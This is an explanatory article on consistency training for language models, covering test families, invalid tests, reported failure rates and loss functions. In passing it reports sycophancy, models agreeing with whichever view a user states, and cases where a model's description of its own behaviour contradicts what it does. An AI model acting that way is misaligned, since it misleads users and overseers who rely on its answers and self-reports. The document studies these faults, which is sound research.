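# Consistency tests as a training signal: writing the tests, sampling them and optimising a model against them

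## What a consistency test is and how it can train a model

A consistency test is a set of related questions with a rule that the answers must jointly satisfy. Suppose a forecasting model gives probability 0.7 to "A will happen" and probability 0.5 to "A will not happen". The two probabilities should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.2, so at least one of them is wrong. We can tell this without waiting to see whether A happens or estimating how likely it is. The test also shows that the errors in the two answers add up to at least 0.2, whatever the best probability for A is.

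Consistency training uses such failures to change the model. The trainer runs many tests, measures how badly the model fails them and adjusts it to fail less.

### The definition

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper arguing that developers should train language models this way, separate a relation R between the inputs from a relation S between the outputs. For the forecaster, R is "x₂ is the negation of x₁" and S is "y₁ + y₂ = 1", where x₁ and x₂ are the two statements and y₁ and y₂ the probabilities that the model gives them. Whenever R holds, S must hold too. A scoring function φ turns this into a number:

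φ(x₁, …, xₙ, y₁, …, yₙ) = 1[R(x₁, …, xₙ) → S(y₁, …, yₙ)] − 1

The term 1[…] equals 1 if the implication inside it is true and 0 if it is false, so φ is 0 for a pass and −1 for a failure. An implication with a false first half counts as true, so inputs unrelated by R pass automatically and provide no training signal. In practice the trainer picks inputs for which R holds, so the result depends only on whether S holds.

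In this form, φ gives −1 both to the answers 0.7 and 0.5 and to the answers 0.99 and 0.99, even though the second pair is much further from adding up to 1. The framework also allows graded scores, which training often needs. The violation of a test measures how far the outputs are from satisfying the rule, with zero for a pass. For the forecaster, the simplest choice is |y₁ + y₂ − 1|, which is 0.2 for the first pair and 0.98 for the second.

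Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) had already given nearly the same definition in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, but they required the second relation to hold among the *true* answers, known or unknown, whenever the first holds among the inputs. Under this condition, a failed test means that at least one answer is wrong. Without it, a trainer could choose an R and S that require two answers to have the same length, and a model that broke the rule need not have got anything wrong. In their forecasting example, the second relation is an inequality, so a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage.

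In many tests S is sameness, as when two paraphrases of a question should get the same answer. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) bases its definition of consistency training on this case. In that definition, the trainer minimises the average distance between the model's behaviour on an input under one perturbation and its behaviour under another. The negation test needs the wider definition, since its two answers should usually differ in a prescribed way. Pres and colleagues call a rule that requires sameness an invariance and one that requires a prescribed difference an equivariance. They also extend the scheme to what they call meta-level tests, which compare a model's description of its own behaviour ("I refuse requests of this kind") with the behaviour itself.

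### How ordinary training differs

A language model is a function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Given an input text x, it assigns a probability to each possible output y. Training it requires a loss, a single number that is low when the model does what the trainer wants. The gradient of the loss lists, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. Backpropagation computes the whole gradient in one backward pass through the network, applying the chain rule layer by layer. The trainer then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats with fresh data.

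Fine-tuning trains a model further after its main training, usually on far less data. In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer supplies the desired output for every input, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to that output. Reinforcement learning does not need a desired output. The model produces an output, a scorer gives it a reward, and the update makes outputs with high rewards more probable. The gradient does not have to pass through the scorer, so the scorer can be a program, a person or another model.

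Both methods add up terms that each concern one input, so no term compares the model's outputs on different inputs. The position paper argues that this omission causes a whole group of persistent faults. One example it gives is sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's stated view because the user stated it. If one user suggests that the flavouring MSG is safe and another suggests that it is harmful, the model agrees with both. The two answers contradict each other, but a rater who sees only one conversation may find nothing to object to, and a score for single conversations can miss the fault.

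Training a model well on single inputs might still make it consistent as a by-product. Pres and colleagues accept that this can happen if the model is expressive enough and the data cover enough cases, but they doubt there will be enough data. An older experiment shows that a model can score well on single items and still be inconsistent across them. In *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models*, Li, Gupta and colleagues (2019) tested a model that judged whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. It scored about 90% on the standard test set. If P entails H and H contradicts Z, then P must contradict Z. But among unlabelled triples where the model made the first two judgements, it failed to make the third in about 46% of cases. The model was BERT, which is tiny by present standards, so the figure is no guide to current systems.

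### The training loop

Consistency training replaces the single input with the test as the unit of training. One round goes as follows.

1. **Draw tests.** Take a sample from the battery, the whole collection of available tests. A battery usually holds several test families, each made up of all the tests that share a rule. "A claim and its negation must sum to 1" is one family, and every claim that somebody can write down adds a member.
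2. **Run the model on all inputs of each test.** Each input gets its own context. If the forecaster could see its 0.7 while answering the second question, it could pass by subtraction.
3. **Score the violation.** A checker (the program, person or model that decides whether the outputs satisfy the rule) gives each test its number. The average over the sampled tests is the consistency loss.
4. **Add an anchor.** An anchor is any part of the objective that ties the answers to something other than each other, such as labelled data or closeness to the original model. The total is then: anchor loss + λ × consistency loss, where λ sets how much consistency counts.
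5. **Update the weights.** Use backpropagation if the violation is a smooth function of the model's probabilities, and reinforcement learning if it is not. The same weights produce all the answers, so a single update can move every answer in the test.
6. **Revise the sampling.** Look at which tests the current model fails and choose the next ones accordingly. This is adaptive sampling. A trainer can also skip this step and draw at random throughout.

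Leaving out the fourth step, the anchor, can ruin the training run. *Position* recommends an anchor in general to prevent trivial solutions, which satisfy every test without being informative. In *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026), a model for medical images that was trained only to answer paraphrases alike said "Yes" to every question. The equivalent for a forecaster is to give every question a probability of 0.5.

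The most common variant of this loop in earlier work, according to Pres and colleagues, is a single pass in which the trainer samples answers, discards those that break the rule and fine-tunes the model on the rest. The remaining answers serve as pseudo-labels, which are training targets that the model itself produced. Another variant discards inconsistent answers when the model is used, but this only filters the outputs and leaves the weights unchanged.

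Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, ran most of the loop in a small experiment. They invented 100 named coins, each with a hidden probability of heads, and fine-tuned a language model to produce realistic sequences of flips for every coin. For 50 coins they also taught the model to state the probability. They ran consistency training on 40 of the others, using one prompt to ask for flips of a given coin and a separate prompt to ask for its probability of heads. The score was the likelihood of the flips under the stated probability, and the updates changed only the stated probabilities. They measured fit by R², which is 1 for perfect prediction and negative for predictions worse than always guessing the average. On the 40 coins, R² between the stated and true probabilities rose from −0.40 to 0.60. On the last 10 coins, which were left out of the consistency training, it reached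 0.63, compared with 0.69 for a model that had received the true probabilities of the other 90.

Fine-tuning had already made the model's flips of those 40 coins follow the real biases. Consistency training then transferred that information to the probabilities the model stated, though nobody had told it those probabilities. If the flips had been wrong, the same procedure would presumably have taught the model to report wrong biases just as successfully.

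### Why it appeals to people who work on oversight

A label is a correct answer that comes from a person or a record. Some questions have no label, perhaps because the outcome lies in the future or because the model is better at the task than anyone who could check it. Researchers call the problem of supervising models in these cases scalable oversight. Consistency tests suit it because the checker needs to know only how the answers should relate to each other.

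Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far above human level and rates each position from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). Even an amateur can see that rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change the game when there are no pawns or castling rights, so the rating should stay the same. Across 200,000 such positions, it shifted by more than 0.5 in 0.09% of cases. Humans can hardly assess the engine's individual ratings, but in each of these rare cases they can be sure that at least one of the two ratings is wrong, even if they can't tell which.

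Pres and colleagues raise the objection that consistency tests only replace the work of labelling answers with the work of writing rules and finding sets of inputs to which they apply. They answer that it is often easier to judge whether two responses fit together than to specify the right response. This is plainly true for a claim and its negation. It is less clear when another language model has to decide whether two long answers agree, since its judgement can be wrong. Some relations also still require labels. Testing whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, for example, requires knowing which of its answers were correct, as Pres and colleagues point out.

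The method also has a limit that engineering can't remove. Correct answers always satisfy the rule of a sound test, but wrong answers can satisfy it too. The forecaster passes with 0.7 and 0.3, but also with 0.02 and 0.98. Nor does a failed test show which answer is wrong. If 0.7 was a good forecast of A, training that lowers it to 0.5 repairs the violation but makes the forecaster worse. Africa and Mani write that "consistency is not the same as correctness", and in their experiments consistency training strengthened sycophancy more often than it weakened it.

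### Where the method comes from

Researchers were training networks on rules instead of labels before today's language models existed. Stewart and Ermon (2017), in *Label-Free Supervision of Neural Networks with Physics and Domain Knowledge*, filmed a pillow flying through the air and trained a network to report its height in each frame, using only the fact that the heights of a falling object trace a parabola with a known curvature. The network's heights correlated 90.1% with hand measurements, against 94.5% for a network trained on labels. Stewart and Ermon note that devising such a constraint takes real work, but that the work does not grow with the amount of data. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, scored a network by the probability that its outputs, sampled independently, would satisfy a logical formula. They added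 this score to the ordinary loss with a weight, and with only 100 labelled images of handwritten digits, accuracy rose from 78% to 98%. Li and colleagues translated logical rules about groups of sentences into losses and showed that the usual loss for labelled data is a special case, a rule about one input with a fixed answer. *Deep Learning with Logical Constraints* (2022), a survey of such work, separates methods that put the rule into the loss from methods that build it into the network's structure. For language models, "consistency training" came to mean something narrower, keeping behaviour stable when only the framing of a prompt changes. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) traces that line to work by Chua and colleagues in 2024 and Irpan and colleagues in 2025. The 2026 position paper includes both logical rules and stability across prompts in one definition.

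## Writing the tests

Software engineers have used consistency tests, which they call metamorphic tests, since 1998 to find faults in programs whose correct output is unknown. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) reviewed 1,024 papers and collected 191 rules for language tasks. Most require the output to stay the same after some change to the input. A set of tests used for training needs more variety, because a model can give the same answer when a question is reworded and still contradict itself in other ways.

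### Seven families of tests

The simplest tests check invariance. If f(x) is the model's answer to x, and x′ is a paraphrase of x, then f(x′) should equal f(x). In one test by Cho and colleagues, GPT-4 answered that a premise neither entailed nor contradicted a hypothesis. After they paraphrased the input, it answered that the premise entailed the hypothesis. The paraphrase probably caused the change, unless GPT-4 would also have changed its answer when given the original input again.

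The same rule covers details about the user that have no bearing on the question. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked models to forecast stock returns and added notes such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way." If such a note changes the forecast, the model is responding to something irrelevant. If the detail is the user's opinion and the answer shifts towards that opinion, the failure is sycophancy.

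The negation rule is P(A) + P(not A) = 1, and it is useful to record the sign of the error. If the sums average more than 1 over many claims, the model tends to agree with whatever statement it sees. If they average less than 1, it tends to reject both a claim and its negation. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, added a variant that helps identify the cause of the error. Each of their items has three possible labels, exactly one of which applies. They asked whether the label was X, whether it was not X, and whether it was either Y or Z. "Not X" and "Y or Z" describe the same event, so both should get the probability 1 − P(X). If a model gives that probability to "Y or Z" but not to "not X", it has trouble with the word "not".

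For implication, the rule is P(A) ≤ P(B) whenever A implies B, and the violation is max(0, P(A) − P(B)). A similar ordering holds for quantities that can only move one way. Nobody knows what the men's 100-metre world record will be in 2032, but it can't be slower than the record in 2028. A model that forecasts a slower record for 2032 than for 2028 has made at least one bad forecast. Decisions can also have an order. If a court should grant a defendant bail, it should also grant bail to an otherwise identical defendant with a shorter criminal record.

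Conditional probabilities bring in rules with more than two answers. Bayes' rule requires P(A | B) P(B) = P(B | A) P(A), since both sides equal the probability that A and B both happen. The rule of total probability is

P(A) = P(A | B) P(B) + P(A | not B) P(not B)

Suppose a model gives a 0.4 probability of snow tomorrow, a 0.5 probability that the airport closes if it snows, and a 0.1 probability that it closes if it doesn't. The probability of closure should then be 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.26. If the model gives 0.6 when asked about the closure alone, changing its snow forecast can't make the answers consistent, because a weighted average of 0.5 and 0.1 never exceeds 0.5.

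If a model prefers a to b and b to c, transitivity requires it to prefer a to c. A trainer can test this by showing the model three essays, two at a time, and asking which is better. If the choices form a cycle, no ranking of the essays can reproduce them, which is a serious defect in a model that grades other models' work. The rule assumes no ties and the same standard for every comparison.

Transitivity is also easy to satisfy by chance. Three pairwise choices can come out in eight ways and only two of them are cycles, so a model that guesses passes 75% of the time. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (Richardson, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) measures a rule's informativeness as −log₂ of the share of true-or-false patterns that satisfy it, so rules that are easier to satisfy by chance score lower. A negation rule, which half of the patterns satisfy, scores 1 bit, and an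 implication, which three quarters satisfy, scores about 0.415 bits. A high pass rate is therefore weaker evidence of consistency in some families of tests than in others.

Another family of tests compares a model's answers with its judgement of them. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) reports that ChatGPT in September 2023 answered "15" when asked for 7+8 but "False" when asked whether 7+8=15. If a model only had to approve its own answers, it could pass by approving everything. Li and colleagues therefore asked for a correct answer (r = 1) or an incorrect one (r = −1), chosen at random for each test. A separate prompt then asked whether the answer was correct, giving a verdict v of 1 for "true" or −1 for "false". The model passes if v = r, so one that always approves passes only half the time. A failure means that the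 model either produced the wrong kind of answer or misjudged it. They used this design for arithmetic and for harmful questions. For other tasks, including trivia, they gave the model two options in random order and checked whether it chose the one that agreed with its earlier response, so always picking the first option would also pass only half the time. In June 2023, GPT-4 passed 76% of the tests on average across both designs. With the second design, it passed 95% on trivia questions but only 52% on a task where a persona's beliefs conflicted with the instructions.

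The last family of tests compares a model's description of itself with its behaviour. A tester asks whether the model would refuse a certain request, then makes the request in a fresh context. If m(x) is the predicted behaviour and b(x) the actual behaviour, the rule is m(x) = b(x). Unlike most consistency tests, this one shows which answer is false when the two differ, because the description is a claim about the behaviour. The trainer still has to decide which one to change. Pres and colleagues distinguish training that corrects the description from training that corrects the behaviour. If a model claims that it never gives out home addresses and then gives one out, most trainers would want to correct the behaviour.

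### Making tests in bulk

Training needs far more tests than people can write by hand, so each family of tests needs a way to generate its members. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) defines each check to include a sampler that turns one base question into a complete set of related questions.

Filling in templates is the easiest way to generate tests. Richardson and colleagues took facts from WordNet, a database that arranges words by category, and YAGO, a database of facts about named things, and put them into sentences of the form "A … is a …". Since WordNet records that a golden retriever is a dog and that a dog is a mammal, a program can tell which sentences follow from which. Andrews and Sarkar generated tests without a database. They divided a stock's possible next-day returns into four ranges and asked about every combination of ranges except the empty one and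 the one containing all four. This gives 2⁴ − 2 = 14 events, whose logical relations follow from which ranges each one contains.

Some domains have symmetries that can also serve as consistency tests. In chess, swapping White's and Black's positions creates an equivalent game. If a player has only one legal move, playing it can't change who is winning. A program can apply these rules to hundreds of thousands of positions, and the tests contain no wording that could be misread.

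Language models can write related questions on almost any subject, but their output needs checking. Fluri and colleagues had GPT-4 write three paraphrases of each of 104 questions for their forecasting tests, then removed the invalid paraphrases by hand.

A program can check tests whose structure is explicit. Imel and Qi (2026), in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, wrote 24 small worlds, each with exactly two possible outcomes, such as a token that is either red or blue. A program confirmed that the two descriptions covered every case and never overlapped, but no human raters checked the wording. Another language model can check less regular text. Richardson and colleagues had GPT-5o-mini reject any test with unnatural grammar, a false statement, an obscure subject or a word with two meanings, such as "bat". It removed 27% to 54% of the 2,000 candidates in each family.

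### Invalid tests

A test is invalid if correct answers would break its rule. Invalid tests are the main risk at this stage, because training on them pushes the model from right answers to wrong ones.

Suppose the unemployment rate is 5% and a language model offers these two questions as paraphrases:

- "Will the unemployment rate fall by 20% next year?"
- "Will the unemployment rate fall by 20 percentage points next year?"

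A fall of 20% would take the rate from 5% to 4%, which could happen, but a fall of 20 percentage points is impossible. A good forecaster therefore gives the first question a modest probability and the second zero, and the test counts that difference as a failure. Training the two answers to agree would make at least one of them less accurate.

Human readers can miss less obvious changes in meaning. Fluri and colleagues print one paraphrase that changes "by 2035" to "before 2035", and some readers would count an event in the middle of 2035 under the first wording but not the second. The researchers acknowledge that they may have missed some invalid paraphrases.

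Details about the user cause the same problem. A cup of coffee this morning has no bearing on a stock forecast, but it matters if the user asks whether to go ahead with a fasting blood test. No list of irrelevant details is safe for every question, so somebody has to check each detail against the question it accompanies. Andrews and Sarkar reduce this problem by comparing forecasts that all come with the same note. One of their notes mentions that the user feels optimistic about the stock, which might conceivably be evidence, but forecasts that share a note should fit together whatever it implies.

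Sometimes the rule is wrong. The catalogue by Cho and colleagues includes a rule that removing sentences from a text should leave the output unchanged, but this is false when a removed sentence contains the answer. They ran 36 of their 191 rules on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2, in about 560,000 tests. The models failed 18% of the tests on average. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), an overview from the same research group, gives failure rates of up to 80% for individual rules. Cho and colleagues inspected 937 of the failures by hand and found that only about 60% were real faults. If those 937 were typical, around 7% of all the tests produced false alarms.

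Even a lower rate of invalid tests can account for most of the failures once the model is good. Suppose 50 of 1,000 tests are invalid and a model fails only 2% of the valid ones. It fails 19 of the 950 valid tests, and if it answers the invalid tests correctly, it also "fails" all 50 of them. Invalid tests then account for 50 of its 69 failures, or about 72%. For a weaker model that fails 20% of the valid tests, the share would be 50 in 240, or about 21%. As training succeeds, invalid tests make up a growing share of the failures, and a sampler that favours failed tests will keep selecting them.

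The remedy is to audit a sample of tests before training and again during it. The first sample should be random and drawn separately from each family. Two people, working independently, see the questions and the rule but not the model's answers, and try to think of correct answers that would break the rule. If they find no invalid tests among 60 from a family, the true rate is probably below 5%, since a family with 5% invalid tests would yield a sample with none only about 5% of the time (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046). The second sample should come from the tests that the current model fails, to show how much of the remaining training signal is spurious.

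Richardson and colleagues published an audit of this kind, in which two people judged 50 unfiltered candidates from each family. They accepted 86% in the transitivity family but only 46% in a family about places, which pairs statements such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany". The language model's filter helped, and each person agreed with 88% to 100% of the tests it kept. The 88% comes from one person rejecting three of 25 tests, a sample so small that the true rate of invalid tests could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

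### The first failure rates: chess, forecasts and bail

Besides rotating boards, Fluri and colleagues (2023) gave the chess engine Leela three tests on 400,000 positions from recorded games. Exchanging the two players' positions shifted Leela's rating of the position by more than 0.05, on a scale from −1 to 1, in 0.4% of cases. Playing the only legal move did so in 6.3% of cases, and playing the engine's own recommended move in 19.5%. Shifts above 0.5 occurred in at most 0.03% of cases in each test. Some small shifts after a recommended move are legitimate, because the outcome becomes less uncertain as the game goes on. Giving the engine eight times as much search reduced failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6.

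The forecasting tests used 380 questions in 1,220 variants. Each violation had a scale from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.2 counted as strong. The two OpenAI models they tested had these rates of strong violations:

| Family | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Change over time in one direction | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

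GPT-4 did much better except on Bayes' rule, which Fluri and colleagues take as a sign that complex tests will remain useful as models improve. But comparing families needs some care, because the violation for Bayes' rule is the square root of the difference between the two sides. A difference of 0.04 is therefore enough to reach the threshold of 0.2, while for negation the two probabilities must add up to a number at least 0.2 away from 1.

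They also told GPT-4 to write down the opposite of each question and answer both together, as a rough stand-in for training on negation. Strong failures on negation fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but failures on paraphrase rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and failures on Bayes' rule did not clearly change. This was prompting, not training, but it is a reason to write several families of tests and hold some back for evaluation.

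To test bail decisions, Fluri and colleagues took the records of 1,560 suspects and made ten versions of each in which the record was clearly better or worse. In 78 cases (5%), GPT-3.5-turbo refused bail to the original suspect but granted it to a version with a worse record. They suggest that the rate was low because each case consists of a few facts, so a simple rule is easy to apply.

### Where models stood in late 2026

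Models newer than the ones in those experiments still fail. Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and replaced the separate families with one measure that covers every rule of probability. It treats each stated probability as the price of a bet that pays 1 if the event happens. When the probabilities don't fit together, a bettor can combine bets into a Dutch book, which makes money whatever happens. The violation is the largest profit a bettor can guarantee per unit staked, and it is zero exactly when some probability distribution fits all the answers.

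In one of their examples, a model gave probability 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0 standard deviations, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The first two should add up to the third, but they add up to 0.7833. A bettor can exploit this by buying a third of a bet on each narrow range and selling a third of a bet on the wide one. The payouts always cancel, and the prices leave a profit of (0.8167 − 0.7833) / 3 ≈ 0.011. The answers can also be made consistent by moving each one by at most this amount, and no smaller limit would work.

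Each model forecast the 14 events for 100 combinations of stock and date, answering each question in a separate session. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores (the mean squared error of the probabilities) between 0.197 and 0.216. More coherent models also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91, although some of the newer models may have seen the outcomes in training.

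Andrews and Sarkar used GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent of the 15 models, to look for causes of incoherence. Most of their seven notes made its forecasts less coherent, including the one about coffee and one that mentioned a phone battery at 70%. Irrelevant details could raise the violation tenfold. Closer logical links between the questions also raised it, even when the number of questions stayed the same. A test set made only of simple pairs can therefore make a model look more coherent than it is. The violation almost vanished when all 14 questions were in one prompt. The model could apparently make its answers fit together within one prompt but not across separate conversations, which is where consistency training is meant to help.

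Imel and Qi found much larger gaps in three small open models. They had the models play people who revise their opinions after hearing from their neighbours, so each prompt contained a claim, the person's earlier probability and the neighbours' probabilities. To make the complementary prompt, they replaced the claim with its opposite and every probability p with 1 − p. On 2,304 prompts from a running simulation, Qwen3-4B's two answers added up to 1.18 on average. In the worlds with exactly two outcomes, all three models failed, and the gap was two to ten times as large as the change caused by a paraphrase, so testing with paraphrases alone would have missed most of the problem. On 48 real claims from fact-checkers, the sum differed from 1 by 0.33 on average, but some of the negations that Imel and Qi wrote also changed the tense or modality, so invalid tests may account for part of that figure.

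The result can also depend on how the tester gets a probability from the model. Li, He and Li tried two ways with Qwen3.8-27B, a larger open model. When they used the probability that its first word would be "yes", the probabilities for a statement and its negation added up to a sum that differed from 1 by 0.293 on average, mostly because it was too low. When they asked the model to write the probabilities down, the average difference was 0.122, and the sum tended to be slightly too high. For Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, the difference was 0.064. A trainer has to test the form of answer that people will use, since a correction for one form could make the other worse.

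Growth in size doesn't reliably help either. Richardson and colleagues tested models that had learned to predict text but had no further training as assistants. They counted a test as passed if the model's probabilities made the rule more likely to hold than if every statement had probability 0.5. Within each family of models, the largest did worse than the smallest on transitivity of categories and on implication, while negation stayed poor throughout:

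| Models, smallest and largest | Transitivity | Implication | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3, 270M and 12B | 81.0% → 40.4% | 79.7% → 45.2% | 18.5% → 19.2% |
| Llama-3, 1B and 8B | 52.7% → 35.2% | 68.7% → 50.0% | 23.1% → 22.7% |
| Qwen3, 0.6B and 14B | 76.4% → 56.4% | 82.8% → 64.1% | 17.2% → 20.9% |

The decline on implication comes from how larger models divide probability between narrow and broad words. After "A golden retriever is a", the rule requires "mammal" to be acceptable whenever "dog" is. The smallest Gemma model gave the broad word 0.17 more probability than the narrow one on average, and the largest gave it 0.24 less. Richardson and colleagues rightly warn against concluding that larger models reason worse. People who write about golden retrievers usually call them dogs, so a model that predicts text well should give "dog" more probability. Richardson and colleagues rescale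 the raw probabilities to estimate whether each word is acceptable, but the rescaling multiplies the odds of both words by the same factor, so it can't reverse their order. A perfect predictor of human writing could therefore fail this test, which makes it doubtful as a test of what the model treats as true.

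## Turning a failed test into a loss

A forecaster that gives probability 0.7 to A and 0.5 to "not A" has a violation of 0.2. To train on that number, the trainer has to turn it into a loss and compute its gradient.

### One step by hand

A simple loss for this test is the square of the violation, (y₁ + y₂ − 1)² = 0.04. Its slope with respect to either probability is 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, so lowering either one reduces the loss at the same rate.

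A model computes an unbounded score z, called a logit, and converts it into a probability with y = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The slope of this curve is y(1 − y), which is 0.21 at y = 0.7 and 0.25 at y = 0.5. By the chain rule, the gradients on the two logits are 0.4 × 0.21 = 0.084 and 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1.

Suppose the trainer could adjust the two logits separately. They start at 0.847 and 0. A step of size 1 subtracts the gradients and leaves 0.763 and −0.1, which correspond to probabilities of 0.682 and 0.475. The sum of the probabilities falls from 1.2 to 1.157, and the loss falls from 0.04 to about 0.025.

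Training moved both answers, regardless of which was wrong. The 0.5 moved further only because the sigmoid is steepest there. If the answers had been 0.99 and 0.5, the gradient on the second logit would have been about 25 times the gradient on the first. Training would then have fixed the inconsistency almost entirely by changing the 0.5, even if the 0.99 was the mistake. A trainer who has reason to trust one answer can hold it fixed with a stop-gradient, so that only the other moves.

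### Rules with an "if"

The negation rule is an equation, so the trainer can simply square the error. A rule such as "if A, then B" first has to become arithmetic. Differentiable logic does this by replacing true and false with numbers between 0 and 1, and words such as "and" and "if" with functions of those numbers. Li and colleagues, in their 2019 work on BERT, list three standard translations, where a and b are the probabilities of A and B:

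| | Product | Gödel | Łukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | ab | min(a, b) | max(0, a + b − 1) |
| A or B | a + b − ab | max(a, b) | min(1, a + b) |
| If A, then B | min(1, b/a) | 1 if b ≥ a, otherwise b | min(1, 1 − a + b) |

All three versions agree with ordinary logic when a and b are 0 or 1. They differ for values in between, and each causes a different problem in training. In the Gödel version, the value of a broken implication depends only on b, so training would raise P(B) and never lower P(A). The Łukasiewicz "or" reaches 1 as soon as the probabilities add up to 1, so ten alternatives at 0.1 each are treated as certain to include a true one, and the gradient vanishes.

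A model that gives P(A) = 0.6 and P(B) = 0.4 breaks the rule that A implies B. The hinge loss, max(0, P(A) − P(B)), equals one minus the Łukasiewicz value of the implication and is 0.2 here. Li and colleagues instead use the negative logarithm of the implication's value in product logic, which gives max(0, ln 0.6 − ln 0.4) = 0.405.

A third option is the semantic loss of Xu and colleagues, based on the chance that independently sampled answers satisfy the rule. Here the rule fails if A comes out true and B false, which has probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The loss is therefore −ln 0.64 = 0.446. The three losses look similar at this point but not elsewhere:

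| P(A), P(B) | Rule broken? | Hinge | Log-ratio | Semantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.4 | yes | 0.200 | 0.405 | 0.446 |
| 0.02, 0.01 | yes | 0.010 | 0.693 | 0.020 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | no | 0 | 0 | 0.288 |
| 0.3, 0.5 | no | 0 | 0 | 0.163 |

The log-ratio loss depends on relative error, so it penalises a discrepancy between 2% and 1% more than one between 60% and 40%. This is useful for rare events but unhelpful if the small probabilities are mostly noise.

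If A implies B, the semantic loss still penalises a model that gives each statement a probability of 0.5, although those answers break no rule. The loss treats A and B as independent, so it gives the forbidden combination "A true, B false" a probability of 0.25. But two events with a probability of 0.5 each can satisfy the rule, for instance by always happening together. The semantic loss reaches zero only when P(A) is 0 or P(B) is 1. This does little harm when every statement has a settled truth value that the model ought to know, such as whether a daffodil is a flower. However, a 30% chance of a team winning the cup and a 50% chance of it reaching the final are consistent forecasts, and the semantic loss would still push them towards certainty.

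The same translations also work for longer rules. Suppose a model gives probability 0.9 to "P entails H", 0.8 to "H contradicts Z" and 0.3 to "P contradicts Z". The product version multiplies the first two to get 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the loss is ln(0.72/0.3) = 0.875.

Li and colleagues trained BERT with four such rules about triples of sentences and a symmetry rule that if P contradicts H, then H contradicts P. They added these losses to the ordinary loss on labelled pairs and also applied them to unlabelled image captions. When they trained the model on all the labels, the share of caption pairs that broke the symmetry rule fell from 19.3% to 1.1%, and the share of triples that broke a rule fell from 4.5% to 0.6%. Accuracy on the two labelled test sets changed by no more than 0.2 percentage points.

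Part of this improvement came from the model making fewer of the judgements that the rules apply to. A pair can break the symmetry rule only if the model calls it a contradiction in at least one order, and the trained model did so much less often. In one run on 100,000 caption pairs, contradictions fell from 18,679 to 4,685, while "neutral" judgements rose from 60,473 to 83,670. The share of all triples that violated the rule in the example above fell from 1.8% to 0.2%. But among the triples where the model made the first two judgements, it still failed to make the third in 46.5% of cases, compared with 49.6% before. Symmetry violations fell further on this stricter measure, from 59.7% to 25.5%. Li and colleagues point out that most randomly paired captions really are neutral, so some of the shift may have been correct, but the captions had no labels to show how much.

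Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2024), in *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning*, used the semantic loss to train Macaw-Large, a question-answering language model with 770 million parameters. They trained it on rules such as "if something is a flower, it is mortal" and on facts that appear in the "if" part of rules, then tested it on things it had not seen in training. Its answers satisfied 99% of the rules that applied, up from 83%. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy suited to unbalanced data, rose from 0.81 to 0.96. The same model fine-tuned on the facts without the rules scored only 0.03, because about 90% of the facts were false and it had learned to call almost everything false.

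That comparison overstates the benefit of the rules. Once the trainer states that A is true, "A, and if A then B" holds only if both statements are true, so the loss becomes −ln(P(A) × P(B)), which is the ordinary supervised loss with both statements labelled "true". Training with the rules therefore included labels for the "then" parts, and plain fine-tuning did not have those labels. When Calanzone and colleagues gave both methods 75% of all the facts, each model satisfied 98% of the rules, and plain fine-tuning had a slightly higher F1 score, 0.97 against 0.95.

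### The betting measure as a loss

Each of these losses covers one rule. A trainer can also minimise the betting measure that Andrews and Sarkar used to evaluate models, which covers all the rules of probability at once.

A bettor can sell the forecaster a ticket on A for 0.7 and a ticket on "not A" for 0.5, which are the forecaster's own prices. Each ticket pays 1 if its event happens. Exactly one of the two events will happen, so the bettor collects 1.2, pays out 1 and makes a certain profit of 0.2, or 0.1 per ticket.

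For events E₁, …, Eₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, let bᵢ be the number of tickets on Eᵢ that the bettor buys, with a negative number for tickets sold. Let wᵢ be 1 if Eᵢ happens and 0 if it doesn't. The violation is

L(p) = max over b of [ min over possible outcomes w of Σ bᵢ(wᵢ − pᵢ) ], with Σ|bᵢ| ≤ 1

The bettor chooses the tickets that maximise the worst-case profit. In the example, the best choice is b = (−½, −½), which earns 0.1 whether or not A happens. Finding the best b is a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly when there are few possible outcomes.

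Bruno de Finetti proved that any incoherent set of probabilities gives the bettor a certain profit. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) therefore proposes using L(p) as a training penalty. A model that passes separate tests for negation and implication may still break some other rule of probability, whereas L(p) = 0 means that the answers being scored break none. Andrews trained no models to test the proposal.

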